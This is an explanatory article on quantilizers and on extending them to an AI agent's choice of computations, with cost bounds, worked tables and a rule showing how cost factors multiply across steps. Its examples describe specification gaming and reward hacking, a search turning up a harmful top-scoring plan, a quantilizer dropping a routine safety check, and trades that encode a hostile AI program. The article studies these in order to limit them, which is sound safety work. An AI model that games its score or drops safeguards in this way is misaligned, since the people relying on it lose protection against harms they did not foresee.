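# Quantilizing over which computations an AI agent runs

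## Quantilizers and the choice of what to compute

A quantilizer is an agent that picks at random from the best-scoring fraction of a trusted distribution over options, whereas a conventional optimizing agent takes the option with the highest score. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, introduced the design in 2015 for AI systems whose stated objective only approximates what their operators want. Choosing at random gives up some of the score but limits how much unforeseen harm the agent does on average.

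Writers on quantilizers usually treat the options as actions, such as trades, moves or plans. But before it acts, an agent also has to choose what to compute. A chess program explores some lines of play and ignores others, and a language model working on a hard question tries one approach before another and at some point stops. Each search, simulation or reasoning step is a computation, and the study of how to choose among them is called metareasoning. Quantilization and metareasoning developed in separate literatures. Combining them raises the questions of whether the rule that restrains an agent's choice of action should also govern its choice of computations, and whether the guarantee on harm would still hold.

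### Why an agent might not maximize

Designers rarely write down everything they care about, and an agent that pushes hard on an incomplete objective tends to exploit what was left out. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) lists several cases. A program that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners raised its score by circling endlessly to hit the same boost and never finished the race. Simulated creatures that evolved to move fast grew large legs and then fell over. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's work, gives the example of an agent that is tasked with making money on the stock market and has no regard for whether it causes a crash.

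Some optimization can still help. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a small numerical example with a handful of possible outputs, each with a true reward and a flawed proxy for it. Without any optimization, the average true reward is 0.3085. Favoring outputs with a high proxy score raises it to about 0.666, but favoring them even more strongly lowers it to 0.398. With a different proxy, the true reward falls from the start because that proxy overrates an output that is already easy to reach. A mild optimizer is therefore safer only where the score is roughly accurate for ordinary options and wrong mainly for unusual ones.

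An older idea for restraining an agent is satisficing, or accepting any option that clears a set threshold. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues describe its flaw in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. Suppose an agent must make at least 1,234,567 paper clips with 99.9% probability. The first plan it considers might be to make as many paper clips as physically possible, which may well clear the threshold. Nothing in the rule favors a modest plan over an extreme one. Quantilization adds a distribution that marks some options as ordinary and others as strange.

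### The definition and the cost bound

The base distribution is a trusted distribution over options, and p(a) is the probability it gives to option a. In MIRI's example, the options are actions, weighted by how likely a human is to perform them. For a fraction q between 0 and 1, a q-quantilizer ranks the options by score and keeps them from the top down until their base probabilities add up to q. It then draws one of the kept options at random, in proportion to base probability.

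Every option above the cut receives probability p(a)/q, and every option below it receives zero. An option that straddles the cut receives the remaining probability. Options with equal scores may be ranked in any order. The agent optimizes more strongly as q shrinks. At q = 1 it draws from the base distribution, and as q approaches zero it becomes a maximizer over the options that the base distribution can produce.

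The appeal of the design lies in a guarantee. Let c(a) be the harm that option a would do, and assume only that this cost is never negative. The quantilizer's expected cost is then at most 1/q times the expected cost of a plain draw from the base distribution. The proof needs one observation, which is that the quantilizer's probability for an option, Q(a), never exceeds p(a)/q. Multiplying by the cost and adding up over all options gives

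Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ Σ (p(a)/q) c(a) = (1/q) Σ p(a) c(a).

An agent that samples from the top fraction q of its base distribution multiplies any option's probability by at most 1/q, the cost factor. Its expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times that of the base distribution, which is ten times for the top 10% and a hundred times for the top 1%. This bound holds even if nobody knows how harmful the options are or which ones are harmful.

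The converse also holds. Suppose a policy P satisfies the bound for every non-negative cost. For the cost that equals 1 on a single option a and 0 everywhere else, the bound becomes P(a) ≤ p(a)/q, so P must satisfy the same cap on every option. If P gives probability to one option while a higher-scoring option is below its cap, shifting probability to the higher-scoring option raises the expected score. No such improvement is possible once the top-scoring options are at their caps and the rest have zero probability. A policy with this distribution is the q-quantilizer. Taylor's result is that no other policy with this protection against unknown costs has a higher expected score.

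The guarantee only limits risk relative to the base distribution, so a catastrophe with a base probability of one in a million can become as likely as one in ten thousand when q is 0.01. Its usefulness also depends on the choice of base distribution, which Taylor and colleagues regard as the main problem with quantilizers. The distribution should be safe to sample from at random, and a random draw from its top 1% should solve the task.

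The other condition is that whatever the score omits can only lower true performance. Carey splits an agent's true performance into the explicit score and an implicit part that the designer left out. If the implicit part is never above zero and averages no worse than −k under the base distribution, a quantilizer's true performance is at least its expected score minus k/q. If the implicit part can be arbitrarily good as well as arbitrarily bad, a quantilizer has a guarantee only when q is 1, which means drawing directly from the base distribution. This is because large harms in ordinary behavior may be tolerable only when large benefits offset them, and selecting by score can keep the harms while discarding the benefits. MIRI mentions a related weakness when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility, and another in repeated games.

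### A ten-option example

In a hypothetical example, ten options, A to J, have scores from 10 for A down to 1 for J. The base distribution gives A probability 0.01, B 0.04, C 0.05, D and E 0.10 each, F to I 0.15 each, and J 0.10. Option A also does 1,000 units of harm that the score doesn't count, and the other nine are harmless. Drawing an option from the base distribution gives an expected score of 4.36 and an expected harm of 10.

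At q = 0.1 the quantilizer keeps A, B and C, whose base probabilities add up to 0.1. It picks them with probabilities 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. Its expected score is 8.6 and its expected harm is 100, ten times the base figure. The table shows the results for other values of q.

| q | Probability of A | Expected score | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (base distribution) | 0.01 | 4.36 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 7.8 | 50 |
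| 0.1 | 0.10 | 8.6 | 100 |
| 0.05 | 0.20 | 9.2 | 200 |
| 0.02 | 0.50 | 9.5 | 500 |
| 0.01 (maximizer) | 1.00 | 10 | 1,000 |

Expected harm grows in proportion to 1/q, while the score levels off. Moving from the base distribution to q = 0.2 raises the score by 3.4 points and adds 40 units of harm. Moving from q = 0.02 to maximization raises it by only half a point and adds 500. Expected harm equals the bound in every row because the harmful option has the top score, which is the worst case. If the harm were on F instead, a quantilizer with q of 0.2 or less would avoid it entirely.

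### Drawing N options and keeping the best

Exact quantilization requires calculating how much base probability lies above the cut. Nobody can calculate that for options such as essays or long plans, but samples are often easy to draw. An agent can draw M options from the base distribution, rank them, keep the best qM and choose one of those at random. The probability of choosing any option a is still at most p(a)/q, because a appears M × p(a) times on average among the draws and the agent picks any given kept draw with probability 1/(qM).

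The simplest version is best-of-N sampling, which draws N options and keeps the one with the highest score. An option can be chosen only if it is among the N draws, and the probability of that is at most N times its base probability. Best-of-N therefore has a cost factor of at most N, the same upper bound as a quantilizer with q = 1/N.

The two procedures still differ in how they spread probability below that ceiling. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) derives the exact probability that best-of-N selects a given option when no two options have the same score. If F is the base probability of drawing an option that scores no higher than the given one, and F⁻ is the base probability of drawing one that scores strictly lower, then best-of-N selects the given option with probability F^N − (F⁻)^N.

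With N = 10, best-of-N chooses option A in the example with probability 1 − 0.99^10, or about 0.096, just under the cap of 0.10. It acts like a quantilizer without a sharp cutoff. It chooses A, B or C 65% of the time, whereas the quantilizer always chooses one of them. It chooses D 24% of the time and lower-ranked options the rest of the time. Its expected score is about 8.0, compared with 8.6 for the quantilizer, and its expected harm is 96, compared with 100.

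Researchers often measure how far best-of-N moves from its starting distribution with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio between new and old probabilities. Beirami and colleagues show that the formula in common use, log N − (N−1)/N, is an upper bound on this divergence, not its exact value. For N = 10 the bound is about 1.4, while the quantilizer at q = 0.1 has a divergence of 2.3. However, a low KL divergence does not guarantee a low cost factor, because a policy can make a one-in-a-billion option a hundred thousand times more likely and barely change the average.

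Best-of-N matters here because people already use it. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), related techniques are common in the "Pro" tiers of chat models, which use extra computing power on each answer. N corresponds to 1/q, and raising N carries the risk that the theory predicts. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (2026), a study of models that control robots, found that a larger N makes it more likely that the winning candidate's score is too high.

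### The value of a computation

So far we have taken the scores as given, but in practice an agent has to work them out, and it cannot work out everything. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) separates the object-level decision of which action to carry out in the world from the metalevel decision of which computations to run before acting and when to stop. *Learning to select computations* (Callaway, Gul and colleagues) gives the example of an emergency manager who must decide which cities to evacuate as a tornado approaches. The manager can estimate the damage to each city with slow, noisy simulations, but does not have time to run them all.

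The standard answer goes back to the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald. In their theory a computation has no worth of its own. It is worth running only if it is likely enough to improve the later decision. The value of a computation is the expected gain in that decision minus the cost of the computation. Let b be the agent's present beliefs, b′ its beliefs after running computation c, and U(a) the utility of action a. If c is to be the last computation before the agent acts, its value is

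VOC(c) = E[ max over a of E(U(a) | b′) ] − max over a of E(U(a) | b) − cost(c).

The first term is the value of the best action after the computation, averaged over the computation's possible results. The second term is the value of the best action before the computation. The agent runs the computation with the highest value, or stops and acts if none has a positive value. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) applies the same stopping rule to reasoning in language models.

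Hay and colleagues use a model simple enough to work by hand. An agent must choose between a familiar option, which succeeds with a known probability, and an untried option, whose chance of success is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Success is worth 1 and failure 0. Before choosing, the agent may simulate the untried option, and each simulation succeeds with that option's true probability. After s successes and f failures, the agent estimates the untried option's chance of success as (s + 1)/(s + f + 2). Suppose each simulation reduces the agent's utility by 0.02.

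Suppose the familiar option succeeds half the time, and the agent's initial estimate for the untried option is also 0.5. A simulation of the untried option is equally likely to succeed or fail. A success raises the estimate to 2/3, and the agent switches to the untried option. A failure lowers it to 1/3, and the agent stays with the familiar one. The agent's expected chance of success with the simulation is therefore the average of 2/3 and 1/2, which is 7/12. This is an improvement of 1/12, or about 0.083. Subtracting 0.02 for running the simulation leaves a net value of about 0.063, so the agent should run it.

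Now suppose the familiar option succeeds 70% of the time. The agent would learn as much about the untried option from the simulation as before, but even a simulated success would raise its estimate only to 2/3, which is below 0.7. It would therefore take the familiar option whatever the result. The gain is zero and the value of the simulation is −0.02, so the agent should act at once.

The formula has a known bias because it treats each computation as the last. Two successes in a row would raise the untried option to 3/4, above 0.7. This happens with probability 1/3, so the expected gain is about 0.0167. An agent that simulates once, and again only after a success, runs 1.5 simulations on average. If each simulation lowers utility by 0.02, the plan loses 0.03 on average, which is more than it gains. If each lowers utility by 0.01, the plan loses 0.015, slightly less than it gains, but the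 one-step formula still gives −0.01 and the agent stops without simulating.

Hay and colleagues prove that whenever the one-step rule favors computing, so does the optimal policy, so the rule can misjudge when to stop only by stopping too early. Looking further ahead removes this bias. The full value of a computation therefore assumes that the agent computes optimally afterwards. Even then, the optimal policy runs on average no more computations than the value of perfect information divided by the utility lost to each computation.

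The standard theory also assumes that computations use time or money but do not otherwise affect the world, which is not always true of current agents. *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026), which applies the theory to agents that operate a computer's graphical interface, points out that a tool may return information and act in the same step.

### Who chooses the chooser

Working out the value of a computation is itself a computation. An agent that tried to choose its computations perfectly would therefore first have to decide how to choose them, and *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) concludes that this reasoning never ends. The usual solution, which *Defeasible Decisions* (2013) states openly, is to accept a suboptimal rule at the highest level. In practice, that rule is a low-compute estimator that the designer fixes in advance.

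Such estimators can work well. Russell and Wefald, in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, built an Othello program on the one-step assumption, even though they showed that the assumption fails in general. The program soundly beat a standard search program with the same evaluation function while examining significantly fewer positions. Hay and colleagues used estimates of the value of simulations to guide a Go program. At 10,000 simulated games per move, it won 64% of its games against a version that picked simulations by a standard rule.

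Callaway and colleagues' estimator is a weighted sum of the one-step gain, the gain from perfect information, and the gain from perfect information about only the relevant facts, minus a weighted penalty for computation. A program learns the weights beforehand on practice problems. On choices among two to five untried options, the learned rule's average reward was 0.6535, compared with 0.6596 for the exact optimum and 0.60 for the one-step rule. Deliberating for as long as possible yielded 0.20, because the penalty for computation cancelled most of the reward.

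All of these systems run whichever computation has the highest estimated value, so at the metalevel the agent maximizes an approximate score.

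## The view that the choice of computations should be quantilized too

Quantilizers are meant to replace agents that maximize an imperfect score, so it is natural to extend them to choosing computations. The agent would have a base distribution over computations, rank them by estimated value, and run one at random from the top fraction q. No published paper appears to set out this proposal in full. The motive and several parts of the proposal have been published, but the bounds for computations are derived from Taylor's theorem and are not published findings.

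### Why a mild final choice may not be enough

The motive for this view comes from work on mild optimization, which means pursuing a goal without going to extremes for the last bit of success. The usual example is an AI asked to paint one car pink, which should paint the car and stop, even if more effort would raise the probability of success from 0.999 to 0.9999. According to *Mild optimization*, satisficing, which only requires a good enough result, does not ensure this behavior. Thinking consists of many steps, and at many of them taking the highest-ranking solution is just as easy as taking a random high-ranking one. An agent that seems mild from the outside can therefore still optimize hard in its internal reasoning. Arbital's *Other-izing*, a companion article, adds that even a satisficer with little ability to rewrite itself might create parts of its own reasoning that do not satisfice.

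Both articles discuss this problem for satisficers, but a quantilizer could run into it too. Suppose an early step in a planner draws a million plans from a trusted distribution and passes on the ten with the highest scores. A later step then picks at random from the best five of those ten. Taken alone, the later step is a quantilizer with q = 1/2, and it guarantees only that no plan is more than twice as likely to be picked as it would be in a random draw from the ten. But every plan it can pick is among the best five of a million, so the whole process can make a plan up to 200,000 times as likely as a single draw from the trusted distribution would. If one plan in ten million is harmful and has the top score, the planner carries it out about 2% of the time.

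Quantilizers have some protection against hidden maximizers. MIRI argues that a quantilizer will avoid handing its decisions to a maximizer if that act is bizarre under its base distribution. *Mild optimization* also treats this protection as the key idea, since a satisficer may be willing to turn itself into a maximizer. *Embedded Agency* (2019) is less confident, because a quantilizer has no special reason to preserve its own method when it improves itself or builds new agents.

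These positions are compatible because the protection comes entirely from the base distribution, so it works only against steps that the base distribution makes rare. Building a new maximizing agent may be rare among human actions, but running a wide search and keeping the best result is routine among computations. A rule that ranks finished options also can't restrain the search that produced them, because that search has already run. This is the argument for giving the choice of computations its own rule.

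### What a quantilized controller would do

Some current agents already choose explicitly which computations to run, and a quantilizing rule could govern that choice. *Thinking Before Thinking* (Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in which a controller assigns work to separate workers. In each cycle, the controller updates its account of progress, proposes several computations, weighs them against the remaining budget, and dispatches the one it judges best. When working on a mathematical proof, for example, it might choose between checking an unverified lemma and starting again with another approach. A prompted language model makes this judgment without calculating a numerical value.

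To quantilize the choice of computation, the controller could draw 20 proposals independently from a trusted distribution, rank them by estimated value, and run one of the best four at random. This is the sampling version of a quantilizer with q = 0.2, so no computation would be more than five times as likely as under a single draw from that distribution. The draws need to be independent. If a model instead writes a single list of deliberately varied proposals, it may include unusual ones for variety, and nobody can tell from the list how likely each one was under the trusted distribution.

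Drawing and ranking proposals also uses computation that the agent could spend on the task. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* makes this objection to quantilizing a language model's outputs, because doing so adds little optimization for the computation it uses. In *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, Gillen (2023) mentions one measure of optimization, the number of times the selection halves the set of options. Setting q to 1/16 gives four halvings and takes at least 16 draws, while ten halvings take at least 1,024.

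The objection is weaker for computations if a proposal is a few lines long and the work it describes takes hundreds of model calls. It still applies, though. Dahal and colleagues count the controller's calls against the same budget as the workers', and they found that the overhead can hurt performance when the budget is small.

Other choices have too few options for the rule to have much effect. In *Learning When to Think*, Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (2026) trained a small language model to begin each response by choosing no reasoning, brief reasoning or extended reasoning. Suppose extended reasoning ranks first and has a base probability of 0.3. A quantilizer with q of 0.3 or less would then choose it every time, as a maximizer would.

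### How the bound carries over to actions

Taylor's theorem, when applied to computations, directly bounds only how often the agent runs each one. Safety usually depends on the action that follows, and one more step extends the bound to that action.

Let m(c) be the base probability of computation c, and let K(a|c) be the probability that the agent takes action a after running c. K covers both the randomness in the computation's result and the fixed rule that turns the result into an action. The base process draws a computation from the base distribution, runs it and acts on the result. It takes action a with probability

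B(a) = Σ m(c) K(a|c),

where the sum runs over all computations. A quantilizer runs each computation with some probability n(c), which is at most m(c)/q. It therefore takes action a with probability

Q(a) = Σ n(c) K(a|c) ≤ Σ (m(c)/q) K(a|c) = B(a)/q.

An action may be reachable through many computations. Selection makes each of these routes at most 1/q times as likely, so it makes the action itself at most 1/q times as likely. Multiplying by any non-negative harm h(a) and adding up over actions gives the familiar cost bound,

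Σ Q(a) h(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ B(a) h(a).

If the base process deletes a user's files once in 10,000 runs, quantilizing over its computations at q = 0.2 causes that deletion at most once in 2,000 runs. The bound on actions does not cover harm that a computation does while it is running.

The derivation is a special case of the data-processing inequality, a standard result in information theory. Van Erven and Harremoës (2012), in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, prove it for a family of measures of how far one distribution is from another. The family includes the KL divergence and the logarithm of the largest probability ratio, which is the logarithm of the cost factor. None of these measures can increase when two distributions pass through the same fixed random process. They also show that restricting a distribution to a set of probability q gives a divergence of ln(1/q) on every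 measure in the family. A quantilizer makes this kind of restriction when no option straddles the cut, so its actions are within ln(1/q) of the base process in both KL divergence and the logarithm of the largest ratio.

The step from computation to action often reduces the ratio, because different computations can lead to the same action. *Contraction of Rényi Divergences for Discrete Channels* (Vandenbroucque, Esposito and Gastpar, 2026) derives the minimum reduction when there are finitely many options. When divergence is measured by the largest ratio, a fixed percentage reduction is guaranteed for all starting distributions only if every computation can lead to the same set of actions. The paper also shows that, for a given base distribution, the selection that loses the smallest share of its divergence restricts that distribution to some subset of the options. A quantilizer selects in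 this way, so a designer should plan for the full factor of 1/q.

Gillen extends the bound from a sharp cutoff to any procedure that multiplies each base probability by a weight and rescales the results to add up to 1. The average weight under the base distribution, divided by the largest weight, replaces q. Suppose three modes of reasoning have base probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and weights of 1, 2 and 4. The average weight is 1.9, so the effective q is 1.9/4, or 0.475. No mode becomes more than about 2.1 times as likely as it was under the base distribution, and neither does any action that follows from the mode by a fixed rule.

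The rule does have to be fixed. Kassenaar and colleagues used a single training process for both their model's choice of mode and the reasoning that follows, so the same mode could lead to different answers after training. Comparing how often the model chose each mode before and after training would therefore not bound the change in its answers.

A coding worker of the kind Dahal and colleagues use can read files outside its assigned context and modify its environment, so its instructions do not fully determine what it does. The derivation still covers a single choice from a given state of the environment, since K can include the effects of that state. But once earlier choices have changed the state, the agent is making several quantilized choices in a row, and their cost factors can multiply.

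### When the estimated values are wrong

The derivation doesn't use the estimated values of computations. These estimates determine which computations become more likely, but not how much more likely they can become. Even if the estimates were random, or an adversary picked them to cause the most harm, no action would become more than 1/q times as likely as under the base process. The estimates do affect how much harm occurs below that ceiling. If harmful computations happen to get high estimates, harm moves toward the ceiling.

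This tolerance is useful because good estimates are hard to get. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) notes that finding the optimal sequence of computations is intractable. An agent that already reasons well may even do worse with perfect metareasoning than with none, because it reaches the same solution using more computation.

Language models can allocate their effort poorly. *Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested seven reasoning models on exams of 5, 10 or 20 mathematics questions. The models could see how many points each question was worth and had a single budget of reasoning tokens for the whole exam. They mostly worked through the questions in the order given and used fewer tokens on later ones. The correlation between a question's position and the effort it received averaged −0.34, strengthening from −0.17 on the shortest exams to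 −0.48 on the longest. The correlation between effort and points was never above 0.11. Telling the models to plan their budget made them spread their effort more evenly but did not lead them to favor questions worth more points.

This is indirect evidence, since a model might judge the value of a question correctly and still fail to act on that judgment. Five of the seven models were also fairly small open-weight models, and the other two were versions of DeepSeek-V4. Dahal and colleagues had better results when they made the evaluation a separate step. On a benchmark where agents reconstruct programs, GPT-5.5 passed an average of 71.5% of tests with the full controller and 63.7% when it chose each action in a single call. The two versions also differed in how they used memory and tracked progress, so the gain may not come from better estimates of value. The result still suggests that prompted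 judgments can be good enough to use.

If the estimates of the computations' values carried no information, a quantilizer would choose computations about as well as the base process does and would waste the effort of ranking them. A maximizer with the same estimates would run whichever computation had the most inflated value, however rare that computation was under the base distribution. Quantilization therefore protects against errors in the value of computation just as it does against errors in the scores for actions. But the protection is relative to the base process, which may itself be unsafe.

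### A safe-looking distribution over searches

Suppose an agent draws plans from a trusted distribution in which one plan in ten million is harmful, and the harmful plan scores higher than any other. Such a flaw is plausible because *Embedded Agency* argues that a search through a large and rich enough space is bound to turn up some elements that implement adversarial strategies. The agent's only choice of computation is whether to examine 1, 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 or 1,000,000 plans. The base distribution over these seven options is uniform. The agent then takes the highest-scoring plan it found.

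A search over N plans finds the harmful one with probability 1 − (1 − 0.0000001)^N. The probability is one in ten million for a single plan, about 1% for 100,000 plans and about 9.5% for a million. Averaged over the seven widths, the probability that the base process takes the harmful plan is about 1.5%.

Now suppose computing uses so few resources that wider searches always have a higher estimated value. The table shows what happens as the quantilizer keeps fewer widths.

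| Widths kept | q | Chance of the harmful plan | Ratio to the base process | Largest ratio allowed (1/q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 1 | 1.52% | 1 | 1 |
| Widest three | 3/7 | 3.54% | 2.33 | 2.33 |
| Widest two | 2/7 | 5.26% | 3.46 | 3.5 |
| Widest only | 1/7 | 9.52% | 6.27 | 7 |

The bound holds in every row. At q = 1/7 the ratio is about 6.3 instead of 7 because the widest search accounts for only 90% of the risk in the base process. An agent with nearly a one in ten chance of carrying out the harmful plan is still dangerous.

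Most of the danger was there before any quantilization. The base process is already about 150,000 times as likely to take the harmful plan as a single draw from the trusted distribution over plans. Quantilizing over widths raises this to about 950,000 times. *Embedded Agency* explains the appeal of quantilization with a large heap of apples in which only one is rotten, so an apple picked at random is very likely to be safe. In the search example, the agent instead picks at random among ways of searching the heap, and each way ends with taking the apple that scored highest. A uniform distribution over search widths gives very little information about which actions will follow, even though it looks moderate.

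Best-of-N sampling has a cost factor of at most N, so when the width N is chosen at random, the cost factor of the whole process is at most the average width, which is about 159,000 in the example. Quantilizing the choice of width can raise that average by a factor of up to 1/q, but not above the largest width available.

The penalty for computing also affects the outcome. Suppose ordinary plans have scores spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best of N plans has an expected score of N/(N + 1), which is 0.999 for 1,000 plans and 0.999999 for a million. If the penalty is a millionth of a point per plan examined, the search over 1,000 plans has the highest net value. A quantilizer at q = 1/7 would always run that search and take the harmful plan only 0.01% of the time, far less often than the base process.

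The widest search does best only if examining a plan lowers the score by less than about one hundred-billionth of a point, although this threshold would be higher if a few plans had exceptionally high scores. *Embedded Agency* warns that raising the acceptable level of risk in quantilization seems to improve performance until the agent fails, possibly without warning. Cheaper computing can have a similar effect even if nobody changes q.

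A mild final choice would solve the problem in this example. Suppose the agent always examines at least 100 plans and then picks at random from the best 1% of those it drew. The probability that it picks the harmful plan is then at most one in 100,000 at every width, even if the agent always chooses the widest search. In the earlier shortlist example, the mild final choice failed because it applied only to the ten plans that an earlier step had let through, whereas here it applies to every plan the search drew from the trusted distribution.

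Quantilizing only an agent's actions, and letting it choose its computations freely, works if every search consists of independent draws from a trusted distribution over plans. But many searches revise promising plans, combine them, or build them up piece by piece, and Gillen expects a practical agent to plan this way. It can then be unclear how likely the finished plan was under any trusted distribution. The base process still provides a reference point, since one can run it and observe what it does. But someone has to establish that the base process is safe, and inspecting the distribution over computations is not enough to do so.

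### Safeguards that most computations include

The bound also doesn't prevent a quantilizer from eliminating a common safety check, even without any search for unusual plans. Suppose 90% of the computations in the base distribution include a check, such as testing a change to a program on a copy before applying it to the real system. The other 10% skip the check, and skipping it raises the score. A quantilizer that keeps the top 5% may keep only computations that skip it.

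This outcome is consistent with the bound, because skipping the check becomes ten times as likely and a quantilizer with q = 0.05 can make an event up to twenty times as likely. If unchecked changes cause damage 1% of the time and checked changes never do, the expected rate of damage also rises tenfold, from one run in a thousand to one in a hundred.

The usual way of valuing computations makes this problem likely, because it evaluates the later decision by the agent's own utility function. If a check protects something that the utility function leaves out, its result never changes which action looks best. Its estimated benefit is zero and the resources it uses count against it, so a computation that includes the check scores lower than an otherwise identical one that doesn't.

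How quickly the check disappears depends on q and on how much the check lowers a computation's score. Suppose 10% of computations skip the check, and scores before the check's penalty are spread evenly over the same 1-point range for both groups. If the check lowers the score by 0.1 points, 28% of the computations in the top 5% skip it, and all of those in the top 1% do. Stronger selection can therefore eliminate a safeguard that lowers scores fairly little.

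The cost bound keeps events that are rare under the base distribution fairly rare after selection, but it only weakly protects precautions that are merely common. If a fraction s of base computations skip a check, at most s/q of the selected ones can skip it, so at least 1 − s/q must include it. With s = 0.1 and q = 0.05, this figure is negative, so there is no guarantee and the check could disappear entirely. Guaranteeing that 99% of selected computations include the check at the same q would require that no more than one in 2,000 base computations skip it.

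Designers can avoid this by building the check into every computation or into the fixed rule for acting on results. A quantilizer never selects something its base distribution cannot produce, so a check that is always present remains at any q. But this works only for safeguards someone has thought to require, and much of the appeal of quantilization is that it limits harms nobody has identified in advance.

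## The view that a whole line of reasoning should be quantilized once

An agent working on a hard problem usually runs many computations. It may look for a method, test it, find a mistake and look again, and what it learns at each step affects which computations it considers next. If it quantilizes each choice separately, the cap on harm holds for each choice but can become very weak for the whole sequence. The agent can instead quantilize once over complete reasoning traces, where a reasoning trace is the whole sequence of computations that leads to one action.

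### How cost factors multiply

The following derivation extends Taylor's theorem to a sequence of k choices. Let h stand for everything that has happened before step i, including the results of earlier computations, and let m(c|h) be the base probability of running computation c at that point. A quantilizer that keeps the top fraction qᵢ runs c with probability at most m(c|h)/qᵢ. Once the agent has chosen a computation, each possible result is as likely as it would be under the base distribution. Multiplying the probabilities along a trace gives

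N(trace) ≤ M(trace) / (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₖ),

where N is the trace's probability when the agent quantilizes every choice, and M is its probability when the agent draws every computation straight from the base distribution. The cost factors of stacked choices therefore multiply, and the product also bounds the increase in any non-negative harm that depends on the trace.

The rule applies to levels of choice as well as successive steps. An agent might first choose a planning method, then a computation within that method, then an action. If it keeps the top 10% at each level, it can make a particular combination of choices up to 1,000 times as likely. Twenty successive steps at 50% can multiply a trace's probability by up to 2^20, or about a million, although each step alone at most doubles a computation's probability. One choice over whole traces at 5% can multiply a trace's probability by at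 most 20, however many steps the traces contain. If a harmful trace has a base probability of one in ten million, the single choice can raise it to one in 500,000, while the twenty successive choices can raise it to about 10%.

The product is an upper limit, and a trace reaches it only if all its steps are among the options kept. A designer who wants a guarantee still has to plan for the full product. To hold three levels to a total factor of 10, each level must keep about 46% of its options, since 0.46³ is about 0.1. The split can also be unequal, so one level could keep 20% if the other two kept about 71% each. Holding twenty steps to a total factor of 20 means keeping about 86% of the options at every step, which is very little selection.

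Similar results appear in work on steering language models. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) note in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* that a steered model can make a whole sequence of H steps 2^H times as likely as its base model does, without more than doubling the probability of any single step. Beirami and colleagues analyze a version of best-of-N that draws N continuations for each block of text and keeps the best one. Their upper bound on the KL divergence grows in proportion to the number of blocks. With N = 10, the bound is about 1.4 for one block and 28 for twenty. KL divergence is logarithmic, so it adds across blocks, while cost factors multiply. The corresponding bound on the cost factor for twenty blocks is 10^20.

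Selecting block by block is popular because it is efficient. Beirami and colleagues note that it generally reaches similar trade-offs between reward and KL divergence with an N about a tenth as large, because repeated selection in effect scores an exponentially large number of complete sequences. This also weakens the bound, because an agent that has in effect searched a huge number of traces can find a very rare one.

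### Two games and a dangerous program

Taylor illustrates the difference with two identical games. In each, the agent names a number between 0 and 1 and receives that number as its score. The base distribution is uniform. An agent that quantilizes each game separately at 12.5% always names two numbers between 0.875 and 1. An agent that quantilizes once over pairs of numbers, also at 12.5%, picks at random among all pairs that add up to at least 1.5. Suppose harm occurs only when both numbers are above 0.875. Two random draws from the base distribution both exceed 0.875 one time in 64. The first agent's numbers do so every time, which is 64 times as often, and the second agent's do so one time in eight, which is 8 times as often.

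The second agent also scores less, with an expected total of 1.67 against 1.875, but a fair comparison would give both methods the same total factor. Separate quantilizers reach a total factor of 8 if each keeps about 35%, and their expected score is then 1.65, slightly below the single choice's 1.67. The single choice can never do worse in such a comparison, because quantilizers are optimal for a given factor.

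The gap widens as the number of games grows. The table gives approximate results for twenty such games.

| Method | Largest factor for a sequence | Expected total score |
|---|---|---|
| Base distribution | 1 | 10 |
| Twenty choices, top 86% each | 20 | 11.4 |
| One choice over sequences, top 5% | 20 | 12.7 |
| Twenty choices, top 50% each | about 1 million | 15 |

At the same factor of 20, the single choice improves on the base distribution by almost twice as much as the twenty separate choices do. But keeping the top half in each game scores much better than either, which is why designers are tempted to select at every step.

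Choosing once also improves less on the base distribution as sequences get longer. The top 5% of sequences score 27% more than the base distribution over twenty games, but only about 4% more over a thousand, because good and bad luck mostly cancel out in a long random sequence. The guarantee stays the same, but the agent optimizes little at each step. These figures illustrate the weakness in repeated games that MIRI mentions. Choosing separately for each game would lose the bound. Reasoning may suffer less from this, since a single good idea can account for most of a trace's value, and selecting among traces would then pick out the ones that contain it.

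Taylor's other example shows how ordinary choices can add up to something dangerous. A stock-trading AI buys or sells one share every minute, and the base distribution gives each option a probability of 50%. Another computer records the trades as a string of zeros and ones, and after a million trades it runs the string as a program. If the trades encode a hostile AI, the result is catastrophic. No single trade is unusual, because the base distribution would have made it half the time. But if the program takes up the whole string, the base distribution would produce it with a probability of only one in 2^1,000,000. An agent that quantilizes once over complete sequences at 5% can multiply that probability by at most 20, so it remains negligible. Quantilizing each trade separately at 50% rules out nothing, since the agent could still choose every trade to match the program.

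Taylor adds that quantilizing each trade independently would not lead to this outcome. An agent that ranks each trade by its own profit has no reason to follow the program's code. The danger arises when a trade can rank highly because of the trades expected to follow it.

Scores for computations often account for later steps. Under the full value of computation, a step can rank highly just because it prepares for later ones, and a series of individually common steps can lead to a trace that the base distribution would almost never produce. The one-step value leaves out later steps, which makes it harder for separate choices to work toward a distant result. The product rule therefore matters more to a designer when the agent values its computations more accurately.

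### When harm adds up step by step

The case for quantilizing each step separately depends on how the harms from the steps combine. In Taylor's two games, suppose each number chosen causes some harm and the total harm is the sum of the two. Quantilizing each game at 12.5% then raises the expected harm from each game, and so the expected total, by at most a factor of 8, not 64. The same holds for any number of independent games, so if harm is additive in this way, an agent can quantilize every choice and keep the original bound of 1/q.

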